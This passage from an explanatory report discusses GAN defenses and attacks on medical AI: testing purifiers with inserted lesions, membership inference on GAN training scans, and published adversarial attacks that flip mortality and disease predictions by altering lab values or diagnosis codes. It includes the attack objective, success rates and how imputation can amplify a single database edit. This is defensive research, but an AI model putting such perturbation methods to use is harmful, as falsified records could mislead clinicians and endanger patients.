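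Work on MRI reconstruction suggests a more demanding test. Dong and colleagues describe a 2020 method that searches for small but visible features that disappear when a network reconstructs the scan. Adding such features to the training data improved the reconstruction of small, infrequent structures. Developers of a GAN purifier could run the same kind of search by inserting small lesions at known places in clean scans and recording the smallest ones that survive purification. Radiologists would have to confirm that the inserted lesions were realistic and that the surviving ones still looked like disease. Unlike pixel error or clean accuracy, this test would show which findings the purifier puts at risk.

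### Whether a GAN reveals its training patients

Shipping a GAN purifier also creates a privacy problem for the manufacturer, because the generator was trained on patients' scans. The generator might closely reproduce one of those scans. Even if it doesn't, an attacker who already has someone's scan might be able to work out that it was in the training set. If the set contained only tuberculosis patients, that would reveal the person's diagnosis.

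In 2025, ImageCLEF, a series of public competitions in image analysis, included a task in which teams had to identify the real CT slices used to train a GAN. Teams received 100 real slices from tuberculosis patients that had been used in training, 100 that had not, and thousands of slices generated by the GAN. Areeb, Vashist and Kalinathan (2025), in *Controlling the Quality of Synthetic Medical Images Created via GANs*, built a network that compares a real slice with a generated one and scores the likelihood that the real slice was in the training set.

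The team's best network was 90% accurate in their own test, but their submission scored 48.4% in the official one, about the same as guessing. In their own test, the network found 72% of the used slices, and half of the slices it flagged had been used. Those figures fit an accuracy of 90% only if about a tenth of the test cases were used slices, so a program that always answered "not used" would also have scored about 90%.

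The official result is weak evidence that the GAN protected the patients in its training data, because Areeb and colleagues tried only one family of methods, and a better method might succeed. An attacker who had the generator's weights would also have more information than one who had only generated images. For example, the attacker could run Defense-GAN's search, which measures how closely the generator can reproduce a given scan. If the generator reproduced its training scans more closely than others, the search error would help identify them.

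Researchers have also proposed using GANs to protect privacy. A hospital would train a GAN on its retinal photographs and give an outside developer only generated ones, so that the developer's diagnostic model never had access to a real patient's image. Attackers who probed that model would find it harder to learn whose photographs the hospital had used. The protection depends on the GAN not having copied its training images, and mode collapse could leave the developer with few examples of unusual disease. The method also does not address adversarial examples, so an attacker could still cause a wrong diagnosis by changing a few gray levels in a photograph.

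### Attacks on patient records

Attackers can also target the many medical models that use laboratory results, vital signs or diagnosis codes instead of images. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that predicts whether a patient will die in the hospital. They used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They represented each record as a table of 19 measurements over 48 hours (912 entries), with every measurement scaled from 0 to 1. The model had an AUC of 0.91.

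Their attack looks for an altered record X′ that minimizes

max(s_old(X′) − s_new(X′), 0) + λ · ‖X′ − X‖₁

X is the original record, s_old is the model's score for its original prediction, and s_new is its score for the prediction the attacker wants. The first term reaches zero once the prediction is about to change. The second term adds up the absolute changes to all entries, and a larger λ favors changing fewer of them, usually by larger amounts. Changing 3% of the entries, or about 27, by less than 0.15 each could switch the prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive. Switching a prediction from death to survival was harder.

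Sun and colleagues had full access to the model, and they aimed to help hospitals rather than to demonstrate fraud. If a small error in sodium or creatinine can reverse a prediction, staff should measure those values with particular care.

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) attacked models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from the diagnosis codes of past visits, using insurance claims data. The attack needed only the models' output scores and could replace up to five codes in 20 visits, each with another code from the same category. Averaged over three models, it succeeded for 11.8% of test patients in the heart failure data, 14.6% in the kidney data and 15.3% in the dementia data, compared with about 1% for random replacements.

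These rates are far below those for undefended image models, although five codes is a tight limit. With 15 replacements, the success rate against one heart failure model rose from 23.1% to 30.5%. Ye and colleagues suggest limiting access to records and building models from transformers, but don't propose a GAN. Their results only partly support using transformers. The transformer they tested was the hardest of the three models to fool on the heart failure and dementia data, but on the kidney data the attack succeeded more often against it (12.9%) than against an older recurrent network (8.8%).

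### What counts as a small change to a record

Pixels share a scale, and a change of one gray level is invisible anywhere in an image. The measurements in a medical record have different units. Scaling each one from 0 to 1 puts them on the same numerical range, but equal changes can still differ in clinical importance. If heart rates in the data ran from 40 to 140, a change of 0.15 would be 15 beats a minute, which a nurse could easily notice. In a laboratory test, the same change of 0.15 might be within normal measurement error.

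Diagnosis codes can't change by a small amount, so Ye and colleagues count the codes replaced and require each substitute to come from the same category as the original. In one of their examples, the attack replaced low back pain with a neck condition, a different complaint in the same category. That change and two others lowered the predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. The patient's doctor would probably notice the new codes, though a clerk might not.

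Patients in intensive care may have a blood test only once or twice a day, so Sun and colleagues filled each missing hour with the average of that patient's measured values. For a patient with potassium results of 4.0 and 5.0, the other 46 hours would each be filled with 4.5. If an attacker changed the 5.0 to 5.4 in the hospital's database, all 46 filled values would rise to 4.7, so one edit would alter 47 entries in the model's input. The attack in the study, however, could change a single filled hour, which no edit to the database could do.

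Clinical facts also constrain one another. Sun and colleagues preferred changes to a few entries partly because adding, say, both hypertension and heart failure to a record would invent a new illness. Among their 19 measurements are three that blood chemistry links:

pH ≈ 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure))

A bicarbonate level of 24 and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 give a pH of about 7.4. If an attacker raised only the carbon dioxide value to 50, the record would still show a pH of 7.4 when it should be 7.3. Carbon dioxide and bicarbonate were among the three measurements most useful for causing false predictions of death, so checking them against the recorded pH might catch some attacks without a GAN. The check would also raise false alarms, because the values may not agree when samples were taken at different hours or missing values were filled in with averages.

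### GANs built for records

GANs for patient records have been developed mainly to supply data. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* (Ghosheh, Li and Zhu, 2022) groups the work up to January 2022 under five uses, which do not include defense against adversarial examples. The five are generating records, enlarging training sets, filling in missing values, estimating the effects of treatments and preserving privacy.

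Ghosheh and colleagues describe obstacles to generating patient records that would also affect a defense. The original GAN could not easily generate medical codes, because a generator learns from small adjustments to its output and a code is either present or absent. An early design called medGAN addressed this with an autoencoder, which turns codes into continuous numbers and back. Ghosheh and colleagues also point out that a generated record is much harder to assess than a generated image, which people can judge by looking at it. A purifier could therefore produce an implausible record without anyone noticing.

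Defense-GAN's search would also need a new measure of distance. If each diagnosis code is a separate entry of 0 or 1, replacing low back pain with a neck condition changes two entries, and so does replacing it with heart failure. The squared distance is 2 in both cases, so it cannot guide the search toward the more similar diagnosis.

GANs that fill in missing values may be the easiest to adapt as defenses. A hospital could delete suspicious entries and let the generator estimate them from the rest of the record, leaving the other entries unchanged. As with a rare lesion in an X-ray, the risk is erasing a real abnormality. A dangerously low sodium result may look suspicious because it is unusual, and replacing it with a typical value would hide the patient's need for treatment.
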